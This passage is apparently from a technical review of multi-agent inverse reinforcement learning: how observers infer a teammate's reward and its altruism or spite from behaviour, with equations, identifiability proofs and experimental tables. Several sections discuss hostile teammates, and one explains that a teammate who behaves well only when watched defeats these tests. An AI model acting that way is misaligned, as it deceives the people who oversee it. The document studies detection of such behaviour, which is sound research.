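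This formula doesn't include the team objective T, so a negative λ doesn't necessarily mean that the teammate opposes the team. Suppose there are two agents, T is the sum of their intrinsic rewards, and an action increases the teammate's intrinsic reward by x and reduces its partner's by y. The action changes the team's return by x − y and the teammate's total reward, which includes the λ term, by x − λy. A self-interested teammate (λ = 0) takes the action whenever x is positive, even if the partner loses much more, so it can be hostile in the sense of lowering the team's return. But only a teammate with negative λ will give up some of its own intrinsic reward to make its partner worse off. The sign of λ therefore distinguishes spite from self-interest, though both can damage the team.

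A negative λ also needn't cause harm. For example, a loyal teammate may gain when a partner who is trying to sabotage the team fails.

In the one-round 2×2 game, λ has no visible effect. Suppose the partner's intrinsic reward is the two points that T gives for a1, and the teammate's is the one point for b1. With λ = −1, the teammate's reward differs from the row-swapped reward only by a constant, but the teammate always prefers b1, as it would with λ = 1. In this model, altruism and spite affect behaviour only when an agent's actions influence which states come next. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that this isn't a serious restriction, because the state can include any interaction between the agents.

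### Why one group leaves spite and self-interest entangled

Suppose a cook can block the pot or step aside, and blocking it makes the partner lose one point on the next step. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the cook's recorded choices show a preference for blocking of 0.9 points. Perhaps λ is 0 and the cook likes that spot. Or perhaps the cook doesn't care about the spot but has λ = −1, which makes the partner's loss worth 0.9 points to the cook after discounting. Both explanations predict that the cook blocks the pot about 71% of the time.

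More observations of the same pair won't help. Under QRE, the formula linking the teammate's action probabilities to its reward becomes

$$\frac1\beta\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}\bar r_k(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big]-V_i(s),$$

where r̄_k(s) is the intrinsic reward that agent k can expect in state s, given how it plays. The altruism term depends on the state but not on the teammate's action. If an observer replaces λ_i with any other number λ′, adding

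$$\frac{\lambda_i-\lambda'}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}\bar r_k(s)$$

to the teammate's intrinsic reward exactly cancels the change. A spiteful teammate thus looks like one that happens to enjoy the states in which its partners do badly. If the partners care about the teammate too, their intrinsic rewards need a matching adjustment, which is almost always possible. Without limits on the rewards or a prior belief about them, one group's behaviour therefore reveals almost nothing about λ.

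### What a second group adds

The cook could now be paired with someone who only delivers finished soups and loses nothing when the pot is blocked. If the cook likes the spot, it will still prefer blocking by 0.9 points. If it was acting out of spite, it no longer has a reason to block and will do so only half the time.

The observer also has to infer, in the same way, what each partner stands to lose from that partner's behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore require every agent to appear in at least two of the recorded groups. This takes only one extra agent and three groups. For example, if two agents play at a time, three agents can play in the pairs (1,2), (2,3) and (1,3).

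The two groups must also give the teammate different problems to solve. Let P_a^g be the matrix of transition probabilities when the teammate takes action a and the other members of g follow their policies. For each action, the observer writes the matrices I − γP_a^g and I − γP_a^{g′} side by side, then stacks the results for all the actions. The theorem requires

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma P_{a^1}^{g} & I-\gamma P_{a^1}^{g'}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma P_{a^{|A|}}^{g} & I-\gamma P_{a^{|A|}}^{g'}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1 .$$

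Each group has its own function V_i, with one value per state, so 2|S| values in total could change to offset an error in the reward. If the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, the only such change is to shift every state's value by the same amount. If two partners behave identically, the left and right halves of the matrix are the same, and the rank can't exceed |S|.

According to the theorem, if β is known and the agents play QREs, the observer can determine every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant if and only if this condition holds for every agent's pair of groups. When it holds, not knowing the λs would therefore add no ambiguity about the intrinsic rewards.

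### A gap in the proof

In a proof in their preprint, Villin and Dimitrakakis examine whether anything could compensate for a change in an agent's altruism level, λ_i. They first consider the agent's value function, which can absorb only a constant shift. Changing λ_i by δ adds δ/(n−1) times the others' total expected reward, and they state that this term can't be constant unless δ is zero.

The weight λ that a teammate places on its partners' rewards can be impossible to infer. Suppose one partner likes chopping vegetables and the other likes washing dishes, each gets a reward of 1 for its favourite task, and both tasks are available in every state. Neither partner places any weight on the teammate's reward. Each partner then chooses its favourite task with the same probability in every state, so its expected reward is the same everywhere. The altruism term therefore adds the same amount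 to the teammate's reward whatever the teammate does, so λ has no effect on the teammate's behaviour and cannot be inferred from any amount of data.

The rank condition doesn't exclude this case. The chopper and the washer behave differently, so the teammate's actions can have different consequences with each of them. A game with two states and two actions can satisfy the rank condition for all three agents and still leave the teammate's λ completely undetermined.

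The next step, which covers changes to the teammate's own intrinsic reward, has a related problem. According to the proof, such a change could work in both groups only if the partners had identical policies and rewards. However, two partners can act differently and still have the same expected reward in each state. The theorem holds only if the others' expected reward differs between the two groups by an amount that varies from state to state. Each kind of compensation is also examined separately in the proof, which doesn't by itself rule out combinations of them.

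The missing condition is, in effect, that the teammate must be able to make its partners better or worse off, because otherwise an observer can't measure its spite. Partners whose expected reward is exactly constant are probably rare, but spite is also hard to measure when a partner's reward barely changes. If the relevant variation is a tenth as large, the observer needs about a hundred times as many observations to estimate λ equally well.

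### Two ways of estimating λ

Checking the rank condition is difficult in practice because the observer doesn't know the policies exactly and can't choose the agents. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore developed two Bayesian methods that combine records from whatever groups are available. Both produce a range of plausible rewards and altruism levels.

The *direct reward posterior* starts with a candidate set of intrinsic rewards and altruism levels. It computes the QRE they would lead to in each group, then scores the candidate by how probable it makes the recorded actions, averaged over plausible values of β. The method is slow because it computes an equilibrium for every candidate, and it works best when each candidate has only one. Some games, such as the stag hunt, can have more than one QRE, although Villin and Dimitrakakis say that QREs are unique.

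The *policy-oriented reward posterior* avoids computing equilibria. It first estimates the policies the agents used, then measures how far those policies are from optimal under each candidate reward, a distance written Δ. Each candidate's weight is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−cΔ), where c determines how strictly the method penalises that distance.

Δ has two versions. The *best-response gap* measures how much an agent could gain by switching to its best policy while the others keep theirs. The *soft-response gap* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much an agent's policy differs from the softmax policy that its reward implies. In the 2×2 game with β = 1, a teammate that plays b1 73% of the time has a soft-response gap of 0 under T and about 0.46 under −T. With c = 10, the gap of 0.46 reduces the weight of −T by about 99%.

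Villin and Dimitrakakis say this second method doesn't assume that agents play a QRE. It does tolerate departures from a QRE, but the soft-response gap still treats softmax behaviour as the ideal. They generated all their test data from QRE policies, so the experiments don't show how well either method handles other kinds of mistakes.

### Results in random games

The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four agents were available, so there were four possible groups of three. The researchers drew each agent's altruism level uniformly from −5 to 5 and gave each agent a reward of 1 for randomly selected state–action pairs. Every method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps, either from one group or divided among all four. The table gives the error in the estimated altruism levels, on a scale where 1 is the expected error of random guessing.

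| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy-oriented, soft-response gap** | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| **Policy-oriented, best-response gap** | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| **Direct reward posterior** | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| **MAMQL** | – | 0.855 |
| **MA-AIRL** | – | 3.313 |

These errors are squared. If random guesses are also drawn uniformly between −5 and 5, an error of 0.024 means the estimates were typically off by about 0.6, and 0.352 means about 2.4. The best method could therefore usually recognise a strongly spiteful agent but might get the sign wrong for a mildly spiteful one.

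MAMQL did only slightly better than guessing, and MA-AIRL did much worse. Their errors for intrinsic rewards were also more than 20 times those of the best method. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted both to use the altruism model and gave them the true β, but didn't extend them to several groups. So the fairest comparison is with the one-group column, where the soft-response method still did better than both.

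The direct method complicates the argument for using several groups, because its error with only one group was 0.059, compared with 0.392 for the best-response method with four. But with a single group, the QRE equation is consistent with any λ, so the extra information must have come from something other than the behaviour.

The prior is a likely source. It favours intrinsic rewards that vary little, and rewards must also stay between 0 and 1. If the teammate's preferences follow its partners' rewards across hundreds of states, a single λ can explain the pattern with a smaller penalty under the prior than hundreds of separate adjustments to the teammate's intrinsic reward. According to the preprint by Villin and Dimitrakakis, the direct method also used a much tighter prior than the policy-oriented method, with a standard deviation of 1/40 instead of 1/6 for the reward parameters. The one-group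 comparison therefore varies the prior as well as the method.

A prior against complicated intrinsic rewards suits random games, where an agent's interests have no connection to its partners' losses. It could easily mislead an observer when two agents want the same scarce resource. A cook who needs the only pot will regularly leave its partner worse off without any spite, but the observer may attribute the pattern to a negative weight λ on the partner's reward.

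In further tests in the preprint, both methods performed poorly when the reward prior was very tight or very loose. With a nearly uniform prior, their estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guessing. Estimates of altruism were more sensitive to the prior's settings than estimates of intrinsic rewards.

The direct method was also less reliable in a second set of games, with four players chosen from six agents. Errors in these games were much smaller with five groups than with one, but dividing the same number of trajectories among more than five groups left less data for each. The direct method performed worse with more trajectories, which Villin and Dimitrakakis attribute to the difficulty of fitting equilibria to larger datasets. In the three-player games, it took about 6,200 seconds with several groups, compared with 384 for the soft-response method.

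### Kind instructions and the wrong reward

Villin and Dimitrakakis then tested whether they could use the recovered rewards to build a helpful partner. They designed a small kitchen based on the game Overcooked, with 3,420 states and three simulated chefs, two of whom worked at a time. One chef got a reward for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for both. The chefs' altruism levels were between −0.25 and 0, so each chef was self-interested or mildly spiteful.

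After inferring the chefs' rewards from 1,000 trajectories, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI agent. The agent maximised that chef's estimated intrinsic reward plus λ_AI times the other chef's estimated reward, with λ_AI ranging from −8 to 8. The remaining chef pursued its true intrinsic reward. The last column of the table shows how much this chef's welfare differed from what it would have been with an agent that knew the true rewards. Lower is better in every column.

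| Method | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error | Partner's welfare error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soft-response method, three groups** | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| **Soft-response method, one group** | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| **MAMQL** | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| **Copying the recorded policies** | – | – | 0.548 |

With three groups, the agent's effect on its partner closely followed the effect of an agent with the true rewards, across the whole range from hostile to kind. With MAMQL's rewards, raising λ_AI didn't help the partner and sometimes hurt it.

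An agent can't reliably help its partner if it is wrong about what the partner wants. For example, a method that fails to recognise spite may assign a chef who blocks the pot a reward for standing there. An agent told to be kind to this chef would then help it stay by the pot, when the chef wanted a soup to deliver. The larger λ_AI is, the more effort the agent devotes to the mistaken goal.

Most of the soft-response method's advantage seems to come from seeing more groups. With only one group, its welfare error was much closer to MAMQL's than to its result with three groups, and its agent's policy was further from the ideal than MAMQL's (0.340 versus 0.254).

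The altruism error of 0.008 is less impressive than it looks. The experiments allowed altruism levels from −5 to 5. If the error is scaled against random guessing over that whole range, 0.008 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.26, slightly more than the range of the chefs' true levels. Assuming that every chef was self-interested would then have given a smaller error. If the scale instead covers only −0.25 to 0, even MAMQL's estimates would have been within about 0.03 of the truth, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. The kitchen experiment is good evidence that several groups help to recover what the chefs want, but much weaker evidence that the method can detect mild spite.

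### When the model doesn't fit the teammate

Both methods need the game's transition probabilities, and the experiments used the largest games the researchers could handle without neural networks. All agents also had the same β. These limits mostly concern scale, but two assumptions about the agents affect what λ means.

The model assumes that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who know each other well. In a new team, however, a teammate might hide the salt because it wrongly believes that its partner dislikes salty soup. An observer who assumes that the teammate knows its partner's tastes will interpret this as indifference or spite, even if the teammate was trying to help.

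The model also assumes that λ is the same whoever is present and whatever the circumstances. That would miss a teammate that is helpful except when unsupervised, or one that dislikes a particular person. Suppose the cook neither gains nor loses by standing by the pot, but Ann and Ben each lose one point when it blocks the pot. If the cook has λ = −1 towards Ann and λ = 0 towards Ben, it will prefer blocking by 0.9 points with Ann and have no preference with Ben. A single λ predicts the same preference with both, so the best compromise is 0.45 points, which is wrong in each case.

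Giving the cook a separate λ for each partner would fit the observed behaviour but bring back the original ambiguity, because the same behaviour could come from a cook that likes the spot, is indifferent to Ann, and steps aside for Ben half the time out of kindness.

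## Does changing the partner's behaviour reveal what watching cannot?

Suppose the partner in the 2×2 game plays a1 nine times in ten, and the teammate chooses with β = 1. A teammate with reward T plays b1 73% of the time, as it would with any partner. Now take a teammate with the reward

$$r_2=(2,\,0;\;0,\,8).$$

The other teammate gains two points from b1 when the partner plays a1 and loses eight when the partner plays a2. Its average gain from b1 is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1, so it also plays b1 73% of the time. Its reward has a correlation of −0.61 with T, but the two teammates behave identically with this partner, so more data from the same pairing would not distinguish them.

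If the partner starts mixing a1 and a2 evenly, and the teammate knows this, the two rewards become easy to tell apart. The teammate with reward T still plays b1 73% of the time. The other teammate's average gain from b1 falls to −3, so it plays b1 only 5% of the time.

The new policy helps because it adds an equation. If x and y are again the teammate's gains from b1 against a1 and a2, and the observer knows β, the two policies give

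$$0.9x+0.1y=1,\qquad 0.5x+0.5y=-3,$$

and the only solution is x = 2 and y = −8. With five actions per player, five sufficiently different partner policies would provide 20 log-ratios, enough to determine all 20 dimensions of the teammate's reward that affect its choices in a single round. The partner-only terms remain unknown. Villin and Dimitrakakis get their extra equations by regrouping the agents, but here the same two agents are enough.

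### When is an estimate good enough to act on?

Bergerault and colleagues study this kind of experiment in repeated *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. In the running example, the partner leads and the teammate follows. Let J(μ) be the leader's expected reward when it commits to policy μ and the follower makes its softmax response. If μ̂ is the policy that looks best according to the estimated follower reward, the leader's loss is

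$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\mu)=\max_{\mu}J(\mu)-J(\hat\mu).$$

*Strategic identifiability* is about whether the observer can learn a reward estimate that keeps this loss small. The estimate may be wrong in ways that never affect the leader's decision.

Even this weaker goal can be impossible if the leader never changes its policy. Bergerault and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any policy the observer has watched, two followers that respond to it identically. For an even mix of a1 and a2, for example, one follower earns 0.75 when the players' action numbers match and 0.25 otherwise, and the other earns the reverse. Against that mix, neither follower prefers b1 or b2, so both play b1 half the time.

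Suppose the leader earns 1 whenever the follower plays b1. It should always play a1 with the follower that likes matching and always play a2 with the one that doesn't. The leader can't tell from the record which follower it has, and any policy it picks will lose some reward with at least one of them. At β = 1, no algorithm limited to this record can guarantee a loss below about 0.077 with probability above one half, however long the record is.

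The lemma's proof uses followers chosen to suit the policy the observer watched, so it doesn't imply that every fixed policy hides every teammate's reward function. A leader who played a1 70% of the time would tell these two followers apart.

Strategic identifiability also differs from detecting hostility. In the running game, a partner who wants to maximise T should always play a1, whether the teammate's reward is T or (2, 0; 0, 8). The team earns about 2.73 per round in the first case and 2.88 in the second. The partner loses nothing by mistaking one reward for the other, so by this criterion the observer already knows enough. The difference matters only if the partner has to play a2, for example because a new task requires scouting.

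### Choosing what to try next

Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Their algorithm begins with a warm-up phase that spreads observations over the leader's actions. In each later round, it finds the weights that make all the follower's past choices most probable. It then picks the leader policy that should add the most information where past observations provide the least, and observes one response.

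The algorithm measures information with the *Fisher information matrix*, which describes how strongly the probabilities of the follower's actions depend on the unknown weights. For the gains x and y in the 2×2 game, one round in which the partner plays a1 with probability p provides

$$\mathcal I(p)=\beta^2\,\pi_2(b1)\,\pi_2(b2)\begin{pmatrix}p^2&p(1-p)\\p(1-p)&(1-p)^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A round is most informative when the teammate is undecided, because the product π₂(b1)π₂(b2) is then largest. The matrix shows which gain the round is informative about. At p = 0.9, the entry for x is 81 times the entry for y. A record from this partner therefore gives little information about y, and the algorithm would switch to policies that play a2 more often.

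After K adaptive rounds, the leader's loss is at most of order R_max d/√K, where R_max is the leader's largest possible reward, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the follower's preferences. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that in the hardest games, with at least 32 features, no algorithm can guarantee an expected loss below

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{44}\sqrt{\frac dK}.$$

In the paper's hard game, only one of the leader's d actions makes the follower slightly more likely to do what the leader wants, and the leader has to find that action. Both bounds shrink as 1/√K, but they depend on d differently. A remark in the paper gives the upper bound as √(d/K), but the theorem it relies on supports only d/√K.

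Earlier work covered parts of this problem. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) studied how much a leader can learn about a follower who makes mistakes. Bergerault and colleagues credit it with showing that such a follower reveals more than a perfectly rational one. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) also chooses the leader's actions to learn about the follower, but its convergence result holds only as the amount of data goes to infinity.

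The main experiment simulated rangers and poachers in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The rangers chose among 23 patrol schedules, and the poacher responded to their policy by choosing one of 23 places to hunt. The poacher's reward had three features: how much of the place the patrol covered, how valuable its animals were, and the product of the two. Under the true weights, full coverage removed two thirds of a place's value.

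The researchers compared methods over 50 runs with up to 1,600 observed poacher actions. On the rangers' original objective, the active method roughly matched or beat the alternatives, including methods that learned from samples of an already solved equilibrium. Its advantage was clearer when the rangers' objective changed after learning, which the researchers tested with ten new objectives chosen from 500 to be as different from one another as possible. This second test is closer to what an observer of a teammate needs, because it measures whether the estimate still works when the partner has reason to act differently.

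The theory doesn't guarantee these results. The warm-up it requires grows exponentially with the strength of the follower's preferences, and for this game the formula gives about 98,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The researchers used either 50 warm-up rounds or none, and the choice made little difference. The model also had only three features, which excluded most other motives in advance, such as a poacher's wish to avoid one particular ranger.

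A synthetic game shows more directly why the leader's choice of policy matters. Only the first of the leader's m actions affected the follower's preferences. When the leader committed to that action, the follower made the choice the leader wanted 88% of the time, compared with 50% otherwise. The active method learned this quickly, but methods that picked leader policies at random did not. The gap widened as m grew. With 20 actions, a leader that commits to the informative action gets about 170 times as much information per round as one that mixes all 20 evenly. Similarly, if a teammate turns against the team in only one unusual situation, an observer has to search for that situation.

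The rangers' and poachers' rewards were exact opposites during training, but the active method's estimate of the poacher's reward doesn't use the rangers' reward. An observer could therefore apply it to a teammate without first deciding whether the teammate is a friend or an enemy.

### Learning while working together

Research on cooperative partners often makes that decision in advance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) defines its problem as a Markov game in which a human and a robot have identical payoffs, which only the human knows. Assuming identical payoffs makes sense for a robot meant to serve someone, but it rules out a hostile teammate from the start.

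*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) also assumes a shared reward. The learner commits to a policy at the start of each episode, and its partner, which knows the reward, responds. In choosing a policy, the learner designs the environment in which its partner acts. If the learner controls the doors of a maze, for instance, each policy creates a different maze, and the partner's route through it gives the learner new information about where the partner wants to go.

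A single well-chosen policy can provably be enough to determine the other agent's reward up to a positive scale factor and a constant, if that agent responds optimally and the learner's policies can produce any transition probabilities. The right policy depends on the reward it is supposed to reveal, so the learner can't pick it at the start. But the learner can check in one episode whether a candidate reward is correct.

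That would be an ideal loyalty test, since the observer already has a candidate, T. But Kleine Büning and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are very demanding. A real partner can open or close doors but can't choose the consequences of every action in every state. Their theorem also assumes that rewards depend only on the state and that the learner sees the other agent's complete policy.

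The practical algorithm needs less control. After each episode, it adds the inequalities implied by the other agent's latest response, picks a reward that satisfies all the inequalities collected so far, and plays the joint policy that would be best under that reward. Its average loss per episode approaches zero if every reward that would make the learner choose a suboptimal policy also predicts a response the other agent wouldn't always make.

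Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the approach on random games with 200 states and on a 7×7 maze. In the maze, the learner unlocked two doors at a time while the other agent moved a cart towards three hidden rewards. Within a few episodes, the learner did much better than one that had seen only the response to its initial policy. When the other agent made mistakes, modelled with a softmax, and the learner saw only trajectories, more data from the initial policy improved the estimate, but data from new policies improved it much more. These averages come from only five or ten runs, but they fit the theory.

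Using the whole algorithm with a suspect teammate would be a mistake, because the algorithm treats the inferred reward as the learner's own goal. If the teammate's reward were −T, a successful learner would help the teammate minimise T. The inequalities are still valid, since they assume only that the teammate responds optimally to its own reward. An observer could therefore keep the inference step and have the partner continue to pursue T.

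*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) makes this separation and lets the learner's reward and the other agent's reward differ in any way. An inner loop fits the other agent's reward to the latest interactions, and an outer loop adjusts the learner's policy to increase the learner's own return. The table compares the learner's returns in four simulated tasks.

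| Task | Both rewards known | Mao and colleagues' method | Shared reward assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **StarCraft, fully cooperative** | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 |
| **Human and robot navigating** | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 |
| **Computer security** | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 |
| **Hiding a target from an adversary** | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 |

Assuming a shared reward works when the reward is shared, but can fail badly when it isn't. The target is 5.03, because the comparison measures how closely the simulated interaction resembles the real one. The higher 7.59 in the last row is not a success, because the researchers computed both sides' policies from the learned rewards, so the learner was playing against a simulated adversary with the wrong goal.

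Mao and colleagues also prove that their method converges at a rate of 1/√K after K updates of the outer loop. It approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help, but the reward it recovers there may still be wrong. Since the learner changes its policy only to increase its own return, it may never try a policy that would reveal the other agent's reward. In the running game, a partner trained this way would settle on a1 and learn nothing precise about y.

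### What a test costs the team

A partner who tests a teammate lowers the whole team's return, whereas a ranger who tries an unusual patrol to learn about poachers bears the loss alone. In the 2×2 game, the team earns an average of 2.53 per round when the partner plays a1 nine times in ten. If the partner plays both actions equally often, the average falls to 1.73 if the teammate's reward is T and to 1.05 if it is (2, 0; 0, 8).

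Changing the partner's behaviour only slightly usually increases the total loss, because for small changes the loss per round grows in proportion to the change, while the information per round grows with its square. The table shows the average number of rounds needed for the evidence to favour the correct reward by 100 to 1, if the observer starts with even odds and considers only these two rewards.

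| Partner's policy during the test | Rounds if loyal | Points lost | Rounds if hostile | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1 80% of the time** | 41.5 | 8.3 | 38.3 | 16.5 |
| **a1 50% of the time** | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| **a1 90% of the time, announced each round** | 7.7 | 0 | 24.1 | −1.5 |

The last row describes a better test for this game. The partner plays a1 exactly as often as before but tells the teammate in advance what it will do in each round. The teammate can then respond to a2 separately, which reveals y directly. A loyal teammate behaves as it did before, so the team loses nothing. A hostile one plays b2 almost every time the partner announces a2, but it also plays b1 more often when the partner announces a1, and the team gains slightly overall. Telling the teammate more about the partner's actions may be enough when changing those actions would harm the team too much.

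However, averages can hide a serious risk. If a2 means leaving the supplies unguarded, a hostile teammate might take everything the first time. Kleine Büning and colleagues measure the expected return lost in each episode, which is reasonable for ordinary mistakes but does not limit the worst outcome. The algorithm of Bergerault and colleagues selects policies without counting losses during testing, because it measures only the loss from the policy the leader adopts at the end. An observer would have to exclude dangerous policies before running either method.

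Excluding some of the partner's policies makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the partner must play a1 at least 80% of the time and can't announce its actions. The observer can learn x from rounds where the partner always plays a1, then estimate y from the 80% policy. Because that policy puts a weight of only 0.2 on a2, measurement errors grow fivefold in the estimate of y. With the same measurement error, the observer therefore needs roughly 25 times as many rounds to estimate y as precisely as it could if the partner always played a2.

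A drill with empty boxes would avoid the danger, but a teammate who knows the boxes are empty has no reason to steal them. Its good behaviour would then be weak evidence of what it would do with real supplies.

### Is the teammate responding to the partner?

These methods assume that the follower knows the leader's policy and adjusts to it. This may be easier to arrange with a teammate than with an opponent, because teams share their plans. But if the teammate doesn't notice the change, the test can wrongly support T. A teammate with reward (2, 0; 0, 8) who still expects a1 nine times in ten will go on playing b1 73% of the time, the same rate the observer expects under T. The observer therefore needs either separate evidence that the teammate knows the partner's new policy or enough time for the teammate's behaviour to settle.

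The inference also assumes that the teammate acts on its reward during the test as it would at any other time. Bergerault and colleagues model each response as a choice about the current round alone, so their follower never considers what the leader might learn from it. The assumption fails if the teammate acts differently when watched, because its choices then depend partly on the consequences of being judged, which are not in the round's reward table.

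Trying more partner policies can't correct this, because every equation relies on the same assumption. If a hostile teammate acts as a loyal one would throughout the test, the estimate will converge on T, and the observer will become more confident in the wrong answer with every round.

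## What have tests on people, robots and trained agents shown?

The hardest teammate to detect is one who behaves well whenever somebody is watching, and published experiments rarely test this case. Most include no hostile teammate at all. Among the simulations covered so far, the keep-away blocker opposed the runner openly, and the Overcooked chefs were at most mildly spiteful. Researchers have also applied reward inference to simulated rescuers and road users, to people sorting onions and to mice. For each of these studies, it matters whether any agent actually worked against the others and whether the recovered reward showed it.

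### Rescuers who start as strangers

Most of these methods assume that the agents know one another's rewards. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) dropped that assumption in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, because people who meet on a task have to work out what their teammates want as they go. Their method, MIRL-ToM, is named after theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others. It starts from a list of *profiles*, which are candidate reward functions for each agent. At each step of the record, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each profile, to estimate what each agent could have believed about its teammate at the time. It then runs maximum entropy IRL on one agent at a time, simulating the teammate according to those changing beliefs.

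The test was a simulated search-and-rescue task with two agents, a medic and an explorer, who could evacuate a victim only by acting together in the same place. The data consisted of 16 trajectories of 25 steps each. Both agents had the goal of rescuing victims, so neither opposed the team.

One of the profiles, however, was hostile, with a reward that was the exact negative of the agent's true reward. When the list contained the true reward, its negative and random behaviour, the method gave the hostile profile a very low final probability for two loyal agents. This was an easy case, because in simulation an agent with the negative reward never searched for, treated or evacuated anyone, which an observer could notice without IRL. A teammate who rescued most victims but abandoned a few would be much harder to spot, and none of the profiles described such a teammate.

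Wu and colleagues also ran IRL on the assumption that the teammate always had the opposite goals. The reward estimates then failed to settle within 30 rounds of training, probably because the recorded medic prepared victims for evacuation, which a medic who expected no help would have no reason to do. An observer might therefore treat a failure to converge as a sign that they have misjudged a partner, but it can have other causes, and the researchers didn't test this use.

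In the runs that did converge, the recovered reward depended heavily on what the method assumed about the teammate. These are the weights for the explorer:

| | Going to a medic who calls for help | Searching | Evacuating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True weights** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **Recovered, using the medic's true reward** | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| **Recovered, with true, negative and random profiles** | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
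| **Recovered, with random, task-focused and social profiles** | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The second row describes an explorer who ignores calls for help, and the third describes one who cares about them more than anything else. Both rewards reproduced the recorded behaviour well. The researchers counted how often each rewarded event occurred and added up the differences from the record, which came to 3.06 for the second row and 2.13 for the third. The true reward scored 2.25 because of random variation, and its negative scored 14.84. An observer who took the weight of 0.01 to mean indifference would have misjudged a helpful teammate, even though the method had a perfect model of the medic.

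The medic's weights were misleading in a similar way. All three runs gave waiting a weight of at least 0.23, when the true value was 0.03. The medic was waiting for help with an evacuation, but the weights implied that it valued waiting itself.

In a further test, the simulated teammates were loyal but at first unsure of each other. Each began by considering it equally likely that the other had its true goals, the opposite goals or no goals. MIRL-ToM still reproduced their behaviour closely.

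### One road user steering another

Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2021), in *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, came closer to inferring a hidden motive. To predict how people and vehicles interact, they modelled agents that each have their own reward and are *boundedly rational*, meaning that they sometimes make mistakes, with probabilities given by a softmax function. Their method approximates the rewards near each recorded trajectory with quadratic functions and the movements with linear equations. The softmax policies then become bell-shaped distributions that can be calculated directly, without training simulated agents. The method adjusts the reward weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

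All the data came from simulations of two agents, not from recorded traffic. In one simulation, the agents approached a crossing, and each received a penalty with a weight of −8 for getting close to the other. The method estimated the weights as −7.1 and −7.3. A single-agent version, which treats the other agent as a moving obstacle, estimated −6.1 and −6.3. Because both agents had the goal of avoiding a collision, this simulation did not test whether the method can detect opposing goals.

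In another simulation, a leader's reward depended on where a follower ended up. The follower gained nothing from being at the leader's chosen spot, but it was attracted to the leader, which used this to draw it there. The true weight on the follower's position in the leader's reward function was 25. The multi-agent method estimated 23.9, while the single-agent version estimated 0 because it assumes that the other agent never reacts. When the researchers changed the attraction to one that a quadratic function fits less well, the multi-agent estimate rose to 34.3, which is too high but still has the right sign.

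They also reversed the attraction so that one agent avoided the other. The second agent, the pusher, could then drive the first towards a chosen place by approaching it. In simulation, the pusher stood still under the single-agent rewards, but under the multi-agent rewards it behaved much as it had in the original data.

This is encouraging for an observer worried about manipulation, since a teammate who lures its partner away from a post has the same kind of motive. However, the researchers had specified which motives the method should consider, including an interest in the other agent's position, so it only had to estimate their weights. In the crossing test, they even fixed every weight except the collision penalty at its true value.

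### Collisions on a sorting line

In *Dec-AIRL*, Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) recorded four teams of two people sorting imitation onions on a conveyor and removing the blemished ones. Each team sorted ten batches of ten onions, which produced 40 trajectories and about 25,000 pairs of joint states and actions. The researchers then used adversarial training to learn a reward and a policy for a robot that would take one person's place.

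Dec-AIRL can't identify a hostile worker because it learns one common reward for both workers. If somebody had deliberately thrown away good onions, the method would have learned that the team valued doing so, and the robot might have copied the habit. The people in this study were demonstrating how to do the job well, so the study didn't test this case.

The study does show how a well-meaning teammate can obstruct its partner. The researchers count "adverse interactions", such as both workers reaching for the conveyor at once. In one case, a robot trained with MA-AIRL wrongly judged that the person's onion was blemished. It predicted that the person would throw the onion away, so it put its own onion on the conveyor just as the person put theirs back. An observer who assumed that the robot knew what the person knew would conclude that it got in the way deliberately.

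Dec-AIRL reduces such errors by basing each agent's policy only on what that agent can observe. Its best policy led to 27 adverse interactions over 2,304 states, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL. In a simulated task where a robot fed a patient, Dec-AIRL averaged 7 adverse interactions per episode and MA-AIRL averaged 12.

The results with a physical robot are less clear. In five sessions of ten onions each, the team using Dec-AIRL found 75% of the blemished onions, compared with 60% for the team using MA-AIRL and 100% for two people. But according to the reported averages, both robot teams removed three blemished onions per session. The percentages differ because the MA-AIRL sessions had five blemished onions and the Dec-AIRL sessions had four.

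### From simulated opponents to mice

Adversarial training needs a simulator, which is rarely available for animals. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, developed a method that works from a fixed record instead. It assigns reward to the state s′ in which the agents arrive:

$$r_i(s')=\Phi(s')^{\top}w_i .$$

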